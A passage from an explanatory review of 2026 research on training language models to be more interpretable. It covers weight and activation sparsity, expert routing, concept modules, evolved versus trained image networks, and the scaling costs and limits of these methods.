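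To measure clarity, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The program learned which parts of the model to disable, by fixing them at their average activation, while keeping the loss on the task below a set limit. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same overall loss.

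The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model uses it.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The full model made that mistake, as did dense models of similar skill. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers had not used this behaviour to find the circuit.

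When Gao and colleagues widened a sparse model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its loss fell and its circuits shrank. The extra parameters therefore made the model both more capable and, by this measure, clearer. Removing more weights from a model of fixed width made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Training on more text usually improved the predictions but enlarged the circuits, so even a sparse model can become harder to explain as it gains skill.

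But the circuits may not show what the full model does. In the 2026 post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori repeated the experiment on models that write simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. However, pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". About 30 parts were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing "he" or "she".

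In another test, the right pronoun matched the gender of the first person in a sentence. Every sentence Drori used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Pruning often found a circuit that failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time. Drori replaced disabled parts with zeros instead of averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but leaves open whether sparse training itself makes models clearer.

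Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by examining one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, looked at where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write rules for when the weight matters. Each rule gets two scores. Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when the weight is restored only where the rule applies. Inverse is the share that disappears when the weight is restored everywhere else. The overall score is:

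score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.002, so recovery is 0.8. Restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase only to 0.009, so inverse is 0.1. The score is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75.

In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights had a rule that held reliably on new text, as did 9.6% in Drori's. In a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's, only 1.5% did. The gap remained among weights with similar effects, so it isn't explained only by dense models having few weights that matter much individually. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual connections clearer, even if pruning overstates how simple the circuits are. Most of the sparse models' weights still had no reliable rule.

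### Letting only a few neurons fire

Developers can instead limit how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on children's stories and compared a sparse model with several dense ones. They scored descriptions of 100 neurons from each network with a detection test, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons per layer | Score |
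|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense model | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Dense model with the same loss as the sparse one | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Dense model with the same width as the sparse one | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse model | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

No dense model matches the sparse one in both size and skill, but comparing it with two dense models comes close to a fair test. One has the same loss but is smaller, and the other has the same width but predicts text better. The sparse model is much clearer than both, so neither size nor skill seems to explain the difference. At a width of 8,192, limiting the number of active neurons raised the score by 0.20, about twice the gain from widening the dense model 32-fold.

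To see how mixing arises, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense set of neurons to imitate the sparse ones. Each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons. The dense version does roughly the same computation, but its neurons are much harder to interpret.

Sparsity makes each part of a network clearer but doesn't necessarily reduce the total effort of explaining the network. The sparse model has eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss, so a full catalogue would be much longer. Explaining a single prediction may still be easy. In 14 of 15 examples, a circuit of no more than 50 neurons nearly reproduced the model's confidence in its answer, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

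A network's clarity may also depend on which of a layer's outputs each neuron can affect. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) altered a mixture of experts so that each expert controls just one of a layer's 768 numerical outputs. They scored each output by how much better its own description fitted it than descriptions of other outputs did. The new design scored 0.523, compared with 0.375 for a dense model and 0.268 for a standard mixture of experts.

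This order doesn't follow size or skill. The new design is clearer than the dense model, even though it has more parameters and a slightly lower loss. The standard mixture is the largest and most capable of the three and the least clear. Herbst and colleagues had suggested that the trend towards sparser routing might make future models inherently transparent. But they studied neurons inside the experts, which can be clear even if the experts' combined output is not, so sparse routing may not be enough to make a model transparent.

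### Extra training objectives

A more direct approach is to reward a model for using concepts that people have already named. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, began by building a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents. They trained a program to label passages with these concepts, then added a concept module to language models just before the layer that chooses the next word. The module splits the model's final activations, h, into three parts:

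h = known + unknown + leftover

The known part is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts. The unknown part is a similar sum for about three times as many concepts, which the model learns without labels. The leftover is whatever these two sums don't capture. Because the last layer only multiplies and adds, the score of every possible word splits exactly into contributions from the three parts. The model is trained to predict text, detect the labelled concepts, and keep the known and unknown parts distinct.

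Madsen and colleagues trained families of models over a thousandfold range of computing power and tracked four measures of interpretability. The table describes each measure and gives its value for their largest model, Steerling-8B, before instruction training.

| Measure | What it records | Steerling-8B | Improves mainly with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | errors in detecting labelled concepts in new text | 0.002 | parameters |
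| Independence loss (lower is better) | overlap between the known and unknown parts | 1.55 | parameters |
| Concept contribution | share of the word scores that doesn't come from the leftover | 0.876 | both |
| Concept alignment | match between a concept's name and the words it promotes, from 1 to 5 | 3.77 | training data |

All four improved with computing power, both in models that write one word after another and in models that fill in hidden words. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) presents this as evidence against the expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. The company developed the method and employs the researchers, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

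Guide Labs also built the design to satisfy these measures. Training directly rewards good results on the first two and encourages a small leftover, which raises the third. Only alignment has no training objective of its own. The study reports the measures only for models with a concept module, so the results can't show that such a model is clearer than an ordinary one.

Some of the values are also less impressive than they look. Concept contribution includes the unknown concepts as well as the known ones. If the known concepts contribute 2 to a word's score, the unknown concepts 5 and the leftover 1, concept contribution is 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875, although the known concepts account for only a quarter of the total. Concept loss is low partly because nearly all the concepts are absent from any given passage. If ten of 33,000 were present, a module that gave every concept the same small probability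 regardless of the text would have a loss of about 0.003.

The improvement with size may not carry over to ordinary models either. Every model had the same list of concepts, so the larger ones had more room for each. Superposition theory predicts that features become clearer when a network widens and the number of features stays fixed, but an ordinary model usually learns more features as it grows. The module also shows only how the final activations lead to a word, not how the earlier layers produced them.

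The module seems to reduce skill only a little. Adding it slightly changed how quickly loss fell with computing power, and the researchers describe the effect as a fixed offset, not a growing penalty. The estimate is imprecise because the module makes up about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% of Steerling-8B, which puts the smallest models at a disadvantage. This distortion is probably why the fitted curves imply that, with unlimited resources, the modified models would predict text better than ordinary ones.

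Steerling-8B scores about 10% below the average of six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The researchers did not train an ordinary 8B model on the same data, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the module.

A single model's clarity can also change during training. In the last third of Steerling-8B's main training run, the overlap between its known and unknown concepts rose sharply. The researchers blamed both a schedule that hid too much of the text and the model's growing reliance on its own concept predictions. They changed the training and reduced the overlap, while the model's benchmark scores improved and its size stayed the same.

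Training objectives can affect clarity even when developers choose them for other reasons. Meta trained its image model DINOv3 to keep the similarities between patches of a picture close to those in an earlier version of the network, because long training otherwise blurs local detail. People located DINOv3's features more accurately than those of DINOv2, a network of about the same size that also learned without labels. DINOv3 also learned from far more pictures and imitated a larger network, so the objective is only one plausible cause. Training two versions that differ only in this objective would isolate its effect.

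### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks that behave identically may still differ in clarity if their training took different paths. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the picture. The researchers can draw each neuron's activation in the same way, which shows everything the neuron does.

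One of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors chose one or more pictures as parents, and the program made small random changes to the networks that drew them. Visitors had no fixed target, and over many generations one line of pictures became a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into one with ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then gave a copy of that architecture random weights and trained it in the usual way to draw the same skull.

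The two skulls look the same, but the networks produce them very differently. In the evolved network, symmetry appears early, and separate neurons control the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network builds the picture from irregular patches and becomes symmetrical only in its final layer. Changing any one of its weights distorts the skull in ways with no obvious meaning.

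Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured because separate mechanisms handle what could be one concept, such as the two matching sides of a face. They also call it entangled because those mechanisms interfere with parts of the picture that should be independent. The researchers found the same contrast for two other pictures, and they did not find a tidier structure when they looked along different directions in activation space.

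Task breadth, skill and parameter count can't explain the difference, because the two networks have the same architecture and the same output for every pixel. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the path. The evolved network began as a small graph, so most of the possible connections in its layered version are probably zero. It may be clear partly because it is sparse, like OpenAI's models. People also chose which pictures survived, and may have favoured networks in which small changes produced recognisable results. Training the same layered architecture with a limit on nonzero weights would show how much of the difference comes from sparsity.

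Some evidence suggests that the path to a solution matters. When Kumar and colleagues applied ordinary training to the original evolved architecture, before converting it into layers, the training failed to reproduce the skull, even though a clear solution existed in that small network.

Whether language models have the same problem is much less certain. Kumar and colleagues point to GPT-3, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that the model has separate mechanisms for what should be one skill, although they did not look inside it. Llama-3.1-8B, however, reuses one small group of neurons for several kinds of addition. Ordinary training can therefore produce shared mechanisms, at least when a model has many related uses for them. A network that draws a single skull has little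 use for symmetry as a general rule.

### Do the gains hold at large scale?

The clearest effects of training come from small networks. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for bringing sparsity to larger ones. The input to each set of neurons must pass through a short list of active features from a fixed dictionary. The program saves memory by calculating the features' directions only when it needs them. The 1.3-billion-parameter model matched a dense model's loss to within 1%, but needed 20 billion training tokens instead of 3 billion.

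Mack and colleagues compared their models' features with those a sparse autoencoder found in a dense model. Their models' features tracked known concepts at least as well, and were better for steering the model and making precise changes to its behaviour. Their models also have to use these features, because everything the neurons receive passes through them, whereas an autoencoder's features might play no part in the original model's computation.

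The table compares the largest models and the costs of each approach.

| Method | Largest model | Comparison with an ordinary model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few nonzero weights | tens of millions of nonzero weights | same loss | 100–1,000 times the computing power |
| Few active neurons | five layers of 16,384 neurons (8,192 in the comparisons) | same loss or same width | 8 times as many neurons for the same loss |
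| One output per expert | 274 million parameters | similar computing power per token | 2.6 times as many parameters |
| Fixed dictionary of features | 1.3 billion parameters | same loss | 8–14 times the computing power for training |
| Concept module | 8 billion parameters | none for interpretability | 4% of the parameters, plus labelling the training text |

Models with sparse weights are inefficient partly because of hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply large blocks of adjacent numbers, and they waste most of that work when the blocks are full of scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues think sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, which rules out training a frontier model this way. They also warn that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case sparsity would reveal a very large circuit instead of a readable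 one.

Sparse training may also improve clarity less at large scale if ordinary large models are already fairly clear. Cammarata estimates that most neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, which is hard to reconcile with the score of 0.605 for a tiny dense model unless large models are clearer or Cammarata's tools are much better. Nobody has yet applied the same tools to sparse and dense models across a wide range of sizes, so the advantage of sparse training could be much smaller at 30 billion parameters than in a model that writes children's stories.

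Developers might not need to train the whole model differently. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and linked the two models' layers with small translators called bridges. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They suggest building a sparse counterpart for only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than explaining everything a frontier model does. So far they have tested bridges only on small models and simple coding tasks.
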